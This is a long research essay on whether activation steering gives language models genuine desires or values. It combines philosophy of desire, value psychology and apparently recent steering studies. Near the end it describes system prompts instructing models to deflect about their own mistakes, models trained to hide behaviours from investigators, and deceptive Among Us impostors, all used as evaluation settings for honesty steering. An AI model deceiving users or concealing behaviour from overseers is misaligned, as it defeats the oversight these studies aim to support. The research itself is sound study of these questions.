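According to holistic theories, a system desires something if it has enough of the usual features of desire, and no single feature is essential. Few philosophers say how many are enough. Functionalists look for an internal state that causes the features, while interpretationists ask only whether the system's behaviour as a whole makes most sense if we treat it as having the desire. On a holistic theory, the steered assistant could be a borderline case, with some features of wanting the novelist to know the truth but not others.

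| Theory | What the assistant would need | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Action-based | To do whatever it believes will get the truth across | Yes, if it changes its approach when different means would work |
| Pleasure-based | To feel pleased when the novelist understands | Unknown if this takes consciousness; otherwise testable |
| Good-based | For the novelist's understanding to appear good to it | Yes, if steering changes how the model evaluates that outcome |
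| Attention-based | To keep attending to apparent reasons for telling the truth | Quite possibly, if it already saw truth as worth telling |
| Learning-based | To use representations of the novelist's understanding to drive reward-based learning | Probably not while its weights stay fixed |
| Holistic | To have enough of these features | Possibly a borderline case |

No one has run these tests on a model steered towards honesty, so the theories' verdicts are mostly conditional. Butlin's *Desire in AI*, a forthcoming handbook chapter, suggests that cases from AI can also help philosophers judge the theories. Human examples are of limited use for this because people who show one sign of desire usually show the others too. A steering vector might produce an assistant that keeps going over the reasons for being honest but never tries another way of getting the truth across when the first fails.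 This assistant would meet Scanlon's condition for desire but not Smith's, so someone who found both theories plausible would have to choose between them.

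## Value: standards that organise many preferences

People can want something badly without thinking it worth having. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes a drug addict who hates being addicted. This addict wants both to take the drug and to stay off it, but wants to act on the desire to stay off it. Frankfurt contrasts them with a "wanton" addict, who has the same two desires but doesn't care which one they act on. Both may take the drug every day, so no one could tell them apart from a record of their choices.

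Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) agrees that wanting isn't valuing, but objects that a desire about one's desires is still only a desire, and someone could be as indifferent to it as the wanton is to the craving. Watson instead ties valuing to people's judgments about what is worth doing. A squash player who is losing humiliatingly may want to smash their racquet into their opponent's face, yet see no good in doing so, not even a little that other considerations outweigh.

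In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis returned to desires about desires and proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it. The unwilling addict desires the drug but doesn't desire to desire it. Frankfurt's case of a doctor who treats addicts is a problem for the simplest version of this definition, because the doctor might want to feel the craving in order to understand it, without thinking the drug worth taking. So the definition probably has to be limited to desires that someone wants to have for their own sake.

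On any of these accounts, a vector could make the assistant want candour without making it value candour. The assistant might try every available way of getting the truth to the novelist, as an action-based theory of desire requires, and still, like the squash player, not value what it wants.

### Three marks of a value

Psychologists describe values in ways that are easier to test. Rees (2006), in *Social Values and Self-Regulation*, reviews research that treats values as abstract, few in number and independent of particular situations, whereas people can have an attitude to anything. A value should therefore affect behaviour in many situations, though not always in the same way. An assistant that values honesty should tell a novelist when the middle third of a book drags, withdraw a criticism that turns out to be wrong, and admit it if it can't judge poetry in Welsh. A steering vector that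 only made the assistant blunter might make it worse at withdrawing criticisms and admitting its limits.

A value also has a priority relative to other values. People rate most values as important, so their priorities show mainly when two values conflict, as honesty and sparing someone's feelings do in the novelist's question. An assistant that always chose candour could still value honesty, as people who think lying is always wrong do, but it should recognise that a candid reply can hurt someone. The price test measures how much of some other good a system will give up, while a conflict of values shows which standard it will set aside.

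The remaining mark of a value is that its holder endorses it, which means treating it as a reason for acting and standing by it on reflection. The unwilling addict has a craving but doesn't endorse it in this way.

### Endorsement when the self-report is steered

If researchers ask the steered assistant whether it stands by its candid replies, the vector that changed those replies may also change its answer. Lu and colleagues found that models pushed towards a wrong answer often invented reasons for it. Similarly, the values people cite may partly follow from the position they already hold. Rees describes a study in which opponents of abortion saw "salvation" as relevant to the issue while supporters saw "freedom" as relevant, even after the researchers controlled for how important each person thought these values were.

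Another option is to switch the steering off and show the assistant what it wrote while steered. The vector then doesn't affect its judgement, but it judges by its old standards. Someone who has become a vegetarian doesn't need the approval of the person they were before. If the unsteered assistant approves of the candid replies, the vector may have brought out a standard it already had. If it disapproves, that doesn't show whether the vector changed its standards or overrode them.

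Comparing the effects of different vectors would help more. If a model steered towards weddings defends its constant talk of weddings as firmly as a model steered towards honesty defends its candour, then a steered model's endorsement is almost no evidence about whether its values have changed. Endorsement would be some evidence if models stood by the effects of some vectors but disowned the effects of others while continuing to show them, as the unwilling addict does.

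Researchers could also look at what the assistant corrects. In Rees's own studies, people felt dejected when they violated values central to them. When they violated less central values, they felt agitated instead, and only in public. So researchers could give the steered assistant a draft review to revise and tell it that nobody will see the result. If it holds honesty as a standard, it should cut flattery and also soften any criticism that is harsher than the manuscript deserves. A vector that only promotes critical language would lead it to cut the flattery but not to soften the criticism.

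None of these tests lets the assistant assess its values from outside the steering. People can't assess their values from outside either, since they judge them partly by those same values.

### Activating a value that is already there

Steering might work by making a value the model already has more salient. Verplanken and Holland (2002) report the closest human parallel in *Motivated decision-making*, which describes six studies of when people's values affect what they do. In the part most like steering, they "primed" environmental values, or brought them to mind, through an unrelated task. People then made consumer choices, for example between televisions that differed in how environmentally friendly they were. Priming made people pay more attention to environmental information, give it more weight and choose greener products, but only if environmental values were central to how they saw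 themselves.

Centrality isn't the same as importance. Someone can sincerely rate protecting the environment as important without its being part of how they see themselves.

A little arithmetic shows why this pattern suggests activation. Suppose the greener television costs more, and the utility gap between it and the cheaper one is

gap = c × s − 1

where c is how central environmental values are to the buyer, s is how active those values are at the moment, and 1 is the advantage of the lower price. Let priming raise s from 0.5 to 1. For a buyer with c = 3, the gap rises from 0.5 to 2, and the chance of choosing the greener television rises from 62% to 88%. For a buyer with c = 0, the gap is −1 whether or not anyone primes them, and the chance stays at 27%. Priming multiplies whatever is there, just as amplified attention multiplies an option's utility. An intervention that gave the second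 buyer the value would raise c itself, and their choices would change.

Sinhababu's account of desire suggested a similar test for models, and researchers could make it more precise. They could train several copies of one model to give honesty different weights, and check those weights by measuring how often each copy chooses honesty over kindness or loyalty without steering. They would then add the same honesty vector to every copy. If the vector only activates an existing value, the log-odds of honest choices should rise in proportion to the weight honesty already has, and should barely change in a copy that is indifferent to honesty. If the vector supplies the value, the indifferent copy should change too. Researchers would first need to check that the vector makes the indifferent copy think or write about honesty, since the training might have changed how that copy represents it.

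The human evidence is less clear-cut than the prediction. *A framework for application of consumer neuroscience in pro-environmental behavior change interventions* notes that other researchers have questioned the reliability of experiments in which priming changes behaviour. Priming can also affect people who give a value low priority. In *Summary of published research*, Sanderson and McQuilkin describe an experiment with 30 people from the most materialistic tenth of a sample of 774. Some spent ten minutes writing about why acceptance, affiliation and broad-mindedness matter, and others wrote about popularity, image and wealth. The first group then expressed a stronger belief in a duty to act on problems such as climate change and child poverty.

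This doesn't refute the activation account, because people can hold a value and give it low priority. The participants' ratings of their own values hardly changed, so what they said seems to have changed more than their priorities did. A steered model could similarly talk like a committed environmentalist without any change in its priorities.

Activating a value may also be too weak to change behaviour, even when almost everyone shares the value. The same summary describes another experiment, on equality, with 168 students. Solving anagrams of words such as "fair" and "balance" did not reduce favouritism towards their own group, but writing down reasons for and against treating people equally did. Facts can be limited in a similar way. In *Values Determine the (In)Effectiveness of Informational Interventions in Promoting Pro-Environmental Behavior*, Bolderdijk, Gorsira and colleagues (2013)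 showed people a film about the harm that bottled water does. The film improved their knowledge, but the researchers argue that such knowledge motivates only people who already consider protecting the environment an important value.

### Schwartz's circle

If values form a system, changing one should affect others. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged ten kinds of value in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Benevolence, which includes being honest, loyal and helpful, is next to universalism, which includes equality and social justice. Power and achievement are on the opposite side from these two. Security, conformity and tradition are opposite stimulation and self-direction.

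*Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, 2009) reports that studies of more than 200 samples from over 70 countries support the circle. Most of these studies asked people to rate the importance of 56 values. Ratings of neighbouring values tended to rise and fall together, while ratings of opposite values were unrelated or moved in opposite directions. The circle describes general tendencies, so neighbours can conflict in a particular case. For example, the novelist's assistant has to choose between politeness, which belongs to conformity, and honesty, which belongs to the neighbouring value of benevolence.

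Maio and colleagues then tested whether interventions on some values affect others as the circle predicts. In one experiment, they made people dissatisfied with how much they held certain values. People then rated those values as more important, along with compatible values that the experimenters hadn't mentioned, and rated the opposing values as less important. Ratings of values a quarter of the way round the circle didn't change. In another experiment, with 112 students, the researchers only primed values. According to Sanderson and McQuilkin, students primed with benevolence offered about an hour of help with future research, compared with about 40 minutes in the control group and 30 minutes among those primed with achievement.

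So changing a value and only activating it can both produce the circular pattern. A steering vector that produced this pattern would be affecting a connected system of values, but the pattern wouldn't show whether the vector had changed a value or only activated it.

The circle can still help separate motivation from association. Rees describes an experiment in which priming a value made people respond faster to both compatible and opposing values. Thinking of honesty and loyalty may bring ambition to mind as a contrast while making it less attractive. If a benevolence vector makes a model mention ambition more often but choose it less often, the vector has probably done more than strengthen associations with a topic.

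### Do value vectors form the circle?

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering vectors for different values are arranged like the values themselves. It used a version of the circle with 20 values and about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that appealed to a value and one that was meant to be neutral. Nearly all the value-based answers came from public arguments that crowdworkers had labelled by value, in sources such as political discussions, newspaper editorials and religious texts. A language model wrote most of the neutral answers.

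The researchers built a vector for each value from 200 of these pairs. They subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one, which removes whatever the vectors share, such as a general tendency to argue for something. Finally, they compared the cosine between each pair of vectors with the cosine that the circle predicts:

predicted cosine = cos(18° × k)

Here k is the number of steps between the two values. Neighbours should have a cosine of 0.95, values five steps apart should be perpendicular, and opposites should have a cosine of −1. The main measure is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual cosines across all 190 pairs of the twenty values.

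Four of the seven steering methods tested compute a direction from the difference between the two sets of activations. The other three search for a vector that makes the model give the desired answer. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B as a base model and after training to follow instructions. The last column shows how much more often, in percentage points, the base model chose the value-based answer when steered.

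| Method | Match with circle, base | Match with circle, instructed | Gain in target answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations without steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |
| *From activation differences* | | | |
| SAS (uses a sparse autoencoder) | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
| *From the desired answer* | | | |
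| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |

The three methods that search for a vector producing the desired answer mostly changed answers about as well as the others, but their vectors did not reliably reproduce the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that these vectors exploit shortcuts, since the search accepts any direction that changes the answer. The same three methods also failed to reproduce the circle in Llama 3.1 8B, but that comparison is less fair because they steered much less well, gaining 6 to 8 points against 18 to 20 for the three strongest methods.

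Even in the best match, the circle accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in how similar the vectors are. Some of that may come from the labels, because crowdworkers could label one argument with several values, so neighbouring values could share arguments. When the researchers favoured arguments with a single label, the correlation for SAS fell from 0.51 to 0.31, though about half of the arguments in that test still had several labels. The correlation for unsteered activations also fell, so the change of sample may explain part of the drop. Rewording all the questions and answers made less difference, which counts against the idea that particular words explain the match.

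Abootorabi and colleagues also steered towards each value and tested the model on questions about the other nineteen. The effect of the vectors from activation differences tended to shrink as the tested value got further from the steered one on the circle. The other vectors showed little of this pattern in Qwen and the reverse in Llama. Before looking for the pattern, the researchers subtracted each vector's average effect and each target value's average gain. A negative score for an opposing value can therefore mean that it gained less than usual, rather than that the model chose it less often.

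### A map of values or the model's own

The circle could appear in a model's activations because people's writing about values follows it. Someone who argues for tradition is more likely to appeal to security than to excitement. A model that learns to predict such arguments will probably represent tradition and security as similar, whichever values it comes to favour. The vectors in this study come from averages over such arguments.

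The comparison between base and instructed models supports this reading. The circle was clearer in the base model, which has learned to continue arguments from every side, than after the training that gives an assistant its usual priorities. If the geometry reflected the assistant's own values, one might expect that training to make the circle clearer. But the training could have rearranged the activations for unrelated reasons, so this evidence is only suggestive.

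A more basic problem is that people with opposite priorities share Schwartz's circle, because it describes how values are related. A monk and a hedge fund manager can agree that humility conflicts with the pursuit of power but disagree about which to live by. A model could reproduce the circle perfectly without having any of the values on it. To learn about the model's own values, researchers would have to find out which ones it favours when it has to choose, and then whether steering changes that order.

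### Steering and training on value conflicts

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested something close to this in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026). They created 1,501 scenarios in which someone asks for advice about a conflict between values, and selected 152 varied value profiles from the questionnaire answers of 959 Americans. For each scenario, their system picked the two relevant values that mattered most to the user and pushed the model's advice towards those values.

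The study compared steering with preference training, which shows a model pairs of replies and makes the better one more likely. Here the training produced a small set of extra weights for each value. The study also tested a prompt that named the values to favour and those to put lower. Another model rated how strongly each reply expressed each value. In the table, "match" is the rank correlation between those ratings and the user's priorities, and "logic" is a model's rating of the reasoning from 1 to 5.

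| Method | Match, Llama | Logic, Llama | Match, Qwen | Logic, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 4.0 | 0.10 | 4.1 |
| Steering | 0.34 | 3.5 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| Preference training | 0.38 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| Prompt | 0.37 | 3.8 | 0.54 | 3.5 |
| Prompt and steering | 0.48 | 3.2 | 0.54 | 2.7 |
| Prompt and training | 0.52 | 3.4 | 0.59 | 3.3 |

Steering did slightly worse than training in Llama and better in Qwen, even though the researchers had tuned it less carefully for Qwen. So changing a model's weights doesn't always reorder its expressed values more than adding a vector does. But steering harmed both models' reasoning more than training did, and in Qwen, combining steering with the prompt didn't improve the match over the prompt alone.

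These ratings warrant some caution because human raters scored the targeted values only 0.19 points higher on a six-point scale in replies written with the prompt than in replies written without it. They didn't rate any steered replies.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that self-enhancement values, such as power and achievement, are the hardest to steer towards, and suggest that these values run against the model's prosocial defaults. That would fit the activation account, on which a vector should do more for values the model already favours. Users who put self-enhancement values first ended up with some of the poorest matches, but they also started with some of the poorest. Averaged over the relevant values, steering alone improved the match in Llama by 0.19 both for these users and for users who put the welfare of others first. In Qwen, the improvements were 0.24 and 0.25 respectively. These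 figures show no sign that steering works better on values a model already favours. The test is indirect, however, because users are grouped by their highest value overall, which may not be one of the two values the system steered towards in a given scenario.

The values in this study are also the user's. The model may be fitting its advice to a person without adopting that person's values, as a careers adviser can help an ambitious client without becoming ambitious.

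One published example suggests a difference between steering and training. A photographer has been offered a six-month residency, but elderly neighbours rely on them for medication deliveries, and their sister needs help with newborn twins. The user puts achievement and independence first. Both the steered and the trained model favoured the residency. The trained model acknowledged the existing commitments and explained why the residency should come first, while the steered model did not mention the neighbours or the twins.

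An adviser who ranks achievement above care can still see what the photographer would be leaving behind, while one who can think only about achievement may give the same recommendation without weighing anything. One example can't establish that steering generally works this way, but researchers could easily test the idea by asking the steered model what the photographer would lose by going, then checking whether its advice changes after it writes its answer.

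## Persistence across contexts and resistance to contrary prompts

A contrary prompt is text that instructs, argues or informs against the behaviour that steering promotes. Asking the steered model what the photographer would lose by going is a mild example. If the model lists the neighbours and the twins and still recommends the residency, that might suggest it really does put achievement first. People often reason this way about each other, as when they conclude that a child who keeps asking for a dog after a year of refusals probably wants one.

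A steered behavior can persist despite contrary prompts without reflecting a change in the model's values. Researchers usually add the steering vector again at every token, so it is applied as strongly in the fiftieth sentence as in the first. Some of the persistence therefore comes from the researcher's repeated intervention rather than from the model.

### Three kinds of contrary prompt

Suppose an honesty vector makes the assistant tell a novelist that the book needs another draft. A researcher could tell the assistant to give only encouragement. A balancing prompt would make gentleness as prominent as candour, for example by having the assistant list what the novelist would gain from a frank reply and from a gentle one. Or the researcher could tell the assistant that its advice is now useless because the publisher has already printed the book.

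Telling a steered model to stop a behaviour mostly tests how strong the steering is. Suppose the log-odds of a candid reply are −1 without steering, the vector adds 3, and an instruction not to be candid subtracts 2. The instruction alone lowers the chance of candour from 27% to 5%, while the instruction and the vector together give 50%. The vector's effect survives the instruction, but so could the effect of a vector that only promoted the word "frankly". Wanting something doesn't guarantee persistence either, since a smoker may put out a cigarette when a host asks. Comparing responses to different instructions is more informative. Someone who values honesty can follow an order to be tactful but should resist an order to lie, whereas someone who is blunt out of habit might resist both equally.

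The balancing prompt is better at detecting salience. In an earlier example, a candid reply was worth +3 for being truthful and −5 for causing hurt. Making truthfulness 1.5 times as salient and raising its value from 3 to 4.5 had the same effect. Now add a prompt that brings both considerations up to 1.5 times their usual salience, whether or not steering has already done so for one of them:

| | Without the balancing prompt | With the balancing prompt |
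|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3 − 5 = −2 (12%) | 4.5 − 7.5 = −3 (5%) |
| Steering makes truthfulness more salient | 4.5 − 5 = −0.5 (38%) | 4.5 − 7.5 = −3 (5%) |
| Steering makes truthfulness more valuable | 4.5 − 5 = −0.5 (38%) | 6.75 − 7.5 = −0.75 (32%) |

If steering only changed salience, the steered and unsteered models should behave alike once the prompt makes truthfulness and gentleness equally salient. A strong vector might keep truthfulness more salient despite the prompt, so researchers should at least check that the steered model describes the benefits of a gentle reply as fully as those of a frank one.

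A fixed tendency to criticise would also persist under the balancing prompt, but the news that the book has been printed can help distinguish it from a value. An assistant that wants the author to write as well as possible should stop recommending another draft and offer help that is still useful, such as corrections for the paperback or advice about the next book. If the assistant merely associates manuscripts with criticism, it will probably keep recommending another draft.

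| What steering changed | Told to stop | Alternative made equally prominent | Told the act is now useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | Depends on strength | Effect disappears | Adapts to serve its old goals |
| Association | Depends on strength | Effect remains | Carries on as before |
| Belief about the situation | Stops if the instruction corrects the belief | Effect remains | Adapts to serve its old goals |
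| Preference for the act itself | Depends on strength | Effect remains | Carries on as before |
| A goal the act serves | Depends on strength | Effect remains | Finds other means to the new goal |
| A value | Obeys only where the value allows | Effect remains | Finds other means, and applies the standard elsewhere |

A steered model that continues a behavior after being told it serves no further purpose may value the behavior itself, just as people who love running will run even if a doctor tells them it does nothing for their weight. Persistence therefore doesn't prove that steering created only an association. If the model adapts instead, that doesn't prove steering created a goal, because the unsteered assistant presumably wanted to help novelists already. The test must use a case where the old and new goals call for different adaptations.

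### How psychologists tell a goal from a word

Psychologists faced a similar problem in research on priming. If people work harder on a task after doing a puzzle containing words such as "strive" and "attain", the words may have given them a goal or only brought the idea of achievement to mind.

In *Automaticity in Goal Pursuit*, Gollwitzer and Bargh look for signs of motivation that earlier psychologists had identified. Kurt Lewin pointed out that motivated people persist through difficulties and return to a task after an interruption. John Atkinson and David Birch added that motivation stays strong, or grows, until people get what they want or actively give it up. By contrast, an idea that has merely come to mind fades quickly.

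Bargh, Gollwitzer and others tested for these signs in experiments published in 2001. In one, people saw words about achievement and then either judged how ambitious someone in a story was or searched for words in a set of Scrabble tiles. At first, the achievement words affected both tasks. After a five-minute delay, their effect on the judgments had disappeared, but their effect on the word search had grown.

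In another experiment, the experimenter left the room and later told people over an intercom to stop searching for words. A hidden camera showed that more than 50% of the primed people kept going, compared with just over 20% of the others. In a third experiment, a staged power cut interrupted the search, and people could then either return to it or rate cartoons, which most people much prefer. In the primed group, 66% returned to the search, compared with 35% of the others. The intercom message resembles a prompt telling a model to stop, and the cartoons resemble a prompt that makes an alternative prominent.

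Goals should also weaken once people satisfy them. Gollwitzer and Bargh describe people who were primed to compete and then expected a future partner to be competitive too. The effect vanished if they had first had a chance to compete at something else. Of these results, this is the closest to the news about the printed book, because in both cases the act is no longer needed. *Seven principles of goal activation* (2007) reviews ways to distinguish goal priming from the priming of other ideas.

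### The replication trouble

The basic effect may not be real. *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* (Harris, Coburn and colleagues, 2013) repeated the simplest of the 2001 experiments, with 98 people in the final analysis and experimenters who did not know who had seen which words. The primed group found 17.8 words on average and the control group 19.4, a difference that was in the opposite direction to the one predicted and small enough to be chance. A second attempt, with 66 people and a five-minute delay, also found no effect. After that, the researchers saw no reason to repeat the experiments on persistence and interruption.

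Other researchers still report an effect. *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship* combines 43 results and finds that priming achievement improves performance and related measures by 0.44 standard deviations on average. But an average of published results will be too high if journals mostly publish successes, and *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* raises that problem for experiments outside the laboratory. The best-established kind of priming involves association and no goal. Harris and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly confirmed simple word priming, in which reading "doctor" helps people recognise "nurse" faster.

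The signs of motivation can still be good evidence of it even if reading a few words rarely produces them. The dispute casts doubt on how easily one person can give another a goal. This matters for steering because a vector's strong effect on behaviour may make it seem obvious that the vector has supplied a goal.

### Which signs carry over to models

Persistent behavior is weaker evidence of a goal in a language model than in a person. *Associations do not energize behavior* defends Lewin's view that associations don't drive people's actions unless some goal is active, and cites research in which apparently purposeless habits turned out to serve goals. If that is right, a person who keeps doing something probably has some goal, though not always the obvious one. A language model has to produce a next token whether or not it has a goal, so an association alone can determine its output.

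The effect of a delay is also hard to interpret, because an idea fades from a person's mind, but everything a model has read stays available to its later layers for as long as it fits in the context. The interruption test works better. Researchers could steer a model during the first half of a task, switch the steering off, give it an unrelated job and then let it choose what to do next. They would need a comparison model that had read the same text without steering, because a half-finished task in the prompt makes a model more likely to finish it, even without steering.

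A drop in the behavior after it succeeds may be the most useful sign of a goal, because constant steering should keep an association going even after success. Golden Gate Claude kept bringing up the bridge after it had already mentioned it. A goal of mentioning the bridge as often as possible would also explain that, but *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 blog post, points out that the model never strategically directed conversations to get more chances to mention it, and just brought it up at inappropriate moments. A commenter on the post recalls that the model would often try to talk about something else, and sometimes briefly succeeded.

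### A model that corrects itself while steering continues

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues studied this kind of recovery systematically in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). They asked five models practical questions, such as how to organise a closet or calculate a probability, while steering them towards unrelated topics. They added a vector from a sparse autoencoder at every token the model generated, and adjusted each vector's strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Another model scored the answers and counted a new attempt only if the steered model explicitly started again.

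In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75. The steering was still active during the second attempt, which included a stray reference to a law of optics.

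Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. About half of these restarts led to a better answer, so it recovered in 3.8% of all trials. The four smaller models recovered in less than 1%. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials, so the behaviour is a response to steering. Vectors made from random Wikipedia articles gave a recovery rate of 3.6%, so the behaviour didn't depend on the autoencoder.

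The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic. Restarts rose to 31.7% and recoveries to 14.8%. About half of the restarts still helped, so the instruction made the model restart more often without making it better at recovering.

These figures are hard to convert into a success rate against steering because some first attempts were already good and needed no recovery, and the scoring did not count recoveries without an explicit restart. McKenzie and colleagues also tried to count gradual recoveries, but people who checked the scores found that the scoring model often marked recovery where there was none.

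### What triggers the correction

Llama might restart an answer because it detects the disturbance in its activations, or because it reads its own off-topic text. To test this, the researchers gave an unsteered copy the opening of a steered answer and let it continue. The copy restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases and improved the answer in about 95% of those. A steered model working on the same questions restarted in only 2 to 3% of cases and improved the answer in about half of those. The off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and active steering seems to make both noticing the problem and recovering from it harder.

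It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. The corrected text might simply give it relevant words to continue from. The researchers tested this with 447 episodes of recovery, scoring relevance on a separate scale. Steered text scored 8.7 without an on-topic opening or a correction. When the researchers supplied an on-topic opening as long as the corrected passage, the steered continuation scored 30.4, compared with 54.5 for the model's own text after a correction. Recent on-topic words therefore account for about half of the improvement.

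Selection may explain part of the remaining half. The researchers counted an episode as recovery only if the later attempt scored higher, so the model's own text came from cases that had gone well. The continuations that followed a supplied opening were not selected this way. A fairer comparison would include every restart, successful or not. The researchers also suggest that the particular words of a correction might provide better context than an ordinary on-topic passage.

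They next looked for features inside the model that contribute to correction. They compared activations on matching and shuffled question-answer pairs and found 26 autoencoder features that differed. Setting all 26 to zero lowered restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. When they instead zeroed random features with similar activity, recoveries rose slightly to 4.2%.

This is decent evidence that the 26 features contribute to recovery, but they don't look like dedicated detectors of off-topic text. About half were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text, and removing either the features that were more active on off-topic text or those more active on relevant text reduced recovery on new questions. The test on new questions was also small, as the reported rates correspond to about 12 recoveries in 239 trials with the features intact and between 7 and 9 after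 removal.

### Does the task goal survive?

In this experiment, steering is the distraction and answering the user's question is the goal. When the model returns to the question while the vector is still active, its behavior resembles Lewin's resumption after an interruption. This suggests that making a topic highly salient doesn't always remove the model's disposition to answer.

A steered model that corrects itself only after reading its own text may still be trying to answer the original question, just as people who ramble often notice by hearing themselves and may still want to make their original point. But human writing also contains many mistakes followed by a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and a better attempt, and a model could continue that pattern without wanting to answer anything. When McKenzie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on examples of self-correction,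 it restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that helped didn't rise. Producing the words of a correction is evidently easier than recovering. The researchers never steered the model during training, though, so the result may reflect their method more than the limits of training.

The question also stays in the prompt while the vector is applied, so both influence every new token. The question's influence may occasionally be stronger, which could explain the recoveries even if the model has no persistent goal. A change of method would be stronger evidence of such a goal. For example, if a vector kept ruining worked examples, a model with the goal of helping the user understand probability might switch to a diagram or a formula.

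The results are therefore weak evidence that a goal can persist when salience changes, and even weaker evidence about values. The researchers mostly excluded abstract features because models have trouble detecting abstract steering as abnormal, and they didn't test steering towards honesty or harmful content. A model that can detect being steered to write about body positions may not detect steering that makes it slightly more ruthless.

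A model can also resist steering for mundane reasons unrelated to any goal. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an attempt to steer Google's Gemma 3 models into saying that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The author thinks this is mostly because larger models store facts more redundantly, which makes it harder for one vector to override them.

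### Honesty against a dishonest system prompt

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) instead used steering to promote honesty and a prompt to oppose it. The system prompt gave the model a job, described a mistake it had made, such as overlooking a security hole in a code review, and then told it either to report truthfully or to deflect. A user then asked about the work. The researchers built the honesty vector from 50 of these scenarios and tested it on 112 others.

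They compared a fixed vector with two methods that act only when a token's activations fall on the dishonest side of a boundary. If ρ is the token's position along the honesty direction and m is the boundary, the "mirror" method changes the position to

ρ' = ρ + 2α(m − ρ)

With m = 2 and α = 1, a token at −1 moves to 5, its mirror image across the boundary. At α = 4, the strength the researchers chose for Llama, it would move to 23. Their "target" method moves every dishonest token to the same point, which they set 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest response.

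Both methods work a little like a thermostat. If a house stays warm on a cold night, that shows the heating works, but not that the house itself tends to be warm. Similarly, under the mirror method, honesty holds up against a hostile prompt partly because the method pushes harder as the activations become more dishonest.

The table gives honesty scores out of 100. An instruction to be truthful, without steering, gave 93 in Llama and 94 in Qwen.

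| Model and method | Told to deflect, no steering | Steering the reply only | Steering the prompt and the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, fixed vector | 24 | 38 | 75 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, target | 24 | 42 | 77 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, mirror | 24 | 42 | 62 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, fixed vector | 31 | 45 | 80 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, target | 31 | 47 | 66 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, mirror | 31 | 39 | 54 |

Steering largely overcame the instruction to deflect, but most of the gain required steering the prompt as well as the reply. Herbster and colleagues suggest that changing how the model processes the prompt weakens the instruction before the model starts to write. If so, the model never processed the contrary instruction at full strength, which makes this a weaker test of whether steering can withstand one. Steering the prompt also means steering more tokens, so part of the difference may just come from the greater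 total amount of steering.

The vector might even make the model represent the instruction as an order to tell the truth, since the honest examples came from an instruction to report truthfully. Asking the steered model what its instructions were could help check this. An honest model that understood them should report that it was told to deflect, while one that misread them should describe an order to be truthful.

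Steering only the reply improves honesty less, but the result is easier to interpret because the model has processed the instruction normally. Steering only the reply also worked for compassion, where a vector raised Llama's score from 25 to 62 despite an instruction to be dismissive. A useful comparison would be to steer with a weddings vector while instructing the model to avoid weddings. If that worked equally well, resistance to a contrary prompt would be weak evidence that steering had changed the model's values.

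The model also stayed honest over five turns in which a simulated user kept asking about different parts of a failure. The steering stayed on throughout, so this shows that its effect didn't wear off, but not that the model had adopted honesty as a goal of its own.

### Does wide transfer point to a value?

A value should affect behaviour in many kinds of situation, so how far the vector transfers matters more than how well it resists one prompt. Herbster and colleagues applied the same honesty vector to Llama-3.3-70B in four new settings. The first, MASK, tests whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure. The second was the game Among Us, in which "impostors" try to deceive their crewmates, and the researchers steered only the impostors. The third, AuditBench, contains models trained to hide a particular behaviour from an investigator. The fourth was a model that the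 researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial data, which made it misbehave on unrelated questions too.

| Setting | What the researchers measured | No steering | Target and mirror methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | Honest answers | 54% | 76–81% |
| Among Us | Games the impostors lost | 49% | 80–95% |
| AuditBench | Hidden behaviours the investigator found | 42–44% | 83–91% |
| Misaligned model | Honest answers on MASK | 46% | 75–79% |
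| Misaligned model | Misaligned answers | 41% | 21–24% |

This is wide transfer for a vector built from 50 scenarios about owning up to mistakes. The effect is unlikely to depend on particular words or one kind of prompt.

Among Us is also the kind of bluffing game that a valence test of honesty needs. Greater attention to the truth should have made impostors lie more successfully, but they lost more often. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to honesty because, they say, their two methods don't measurably harm the model's abilities. But the target method, which produced the 95% figure, also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 16 percentage points, so its impostors may have lost because they played badly. The mirror method lowered the score by only about 3 points, so its 80% figure is better evidence of honesty, though a count of the impostors' truthful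 statements would be better still.

Even if an impostor told the truth, that wouldn't clearly show that it values honesty. Most people who value honesty are happy to bluff at poker, because all the players have agreed to it. An impostor that can't keep its role secret may be strongly disposed to disclose things without understanding when honesty requires it.

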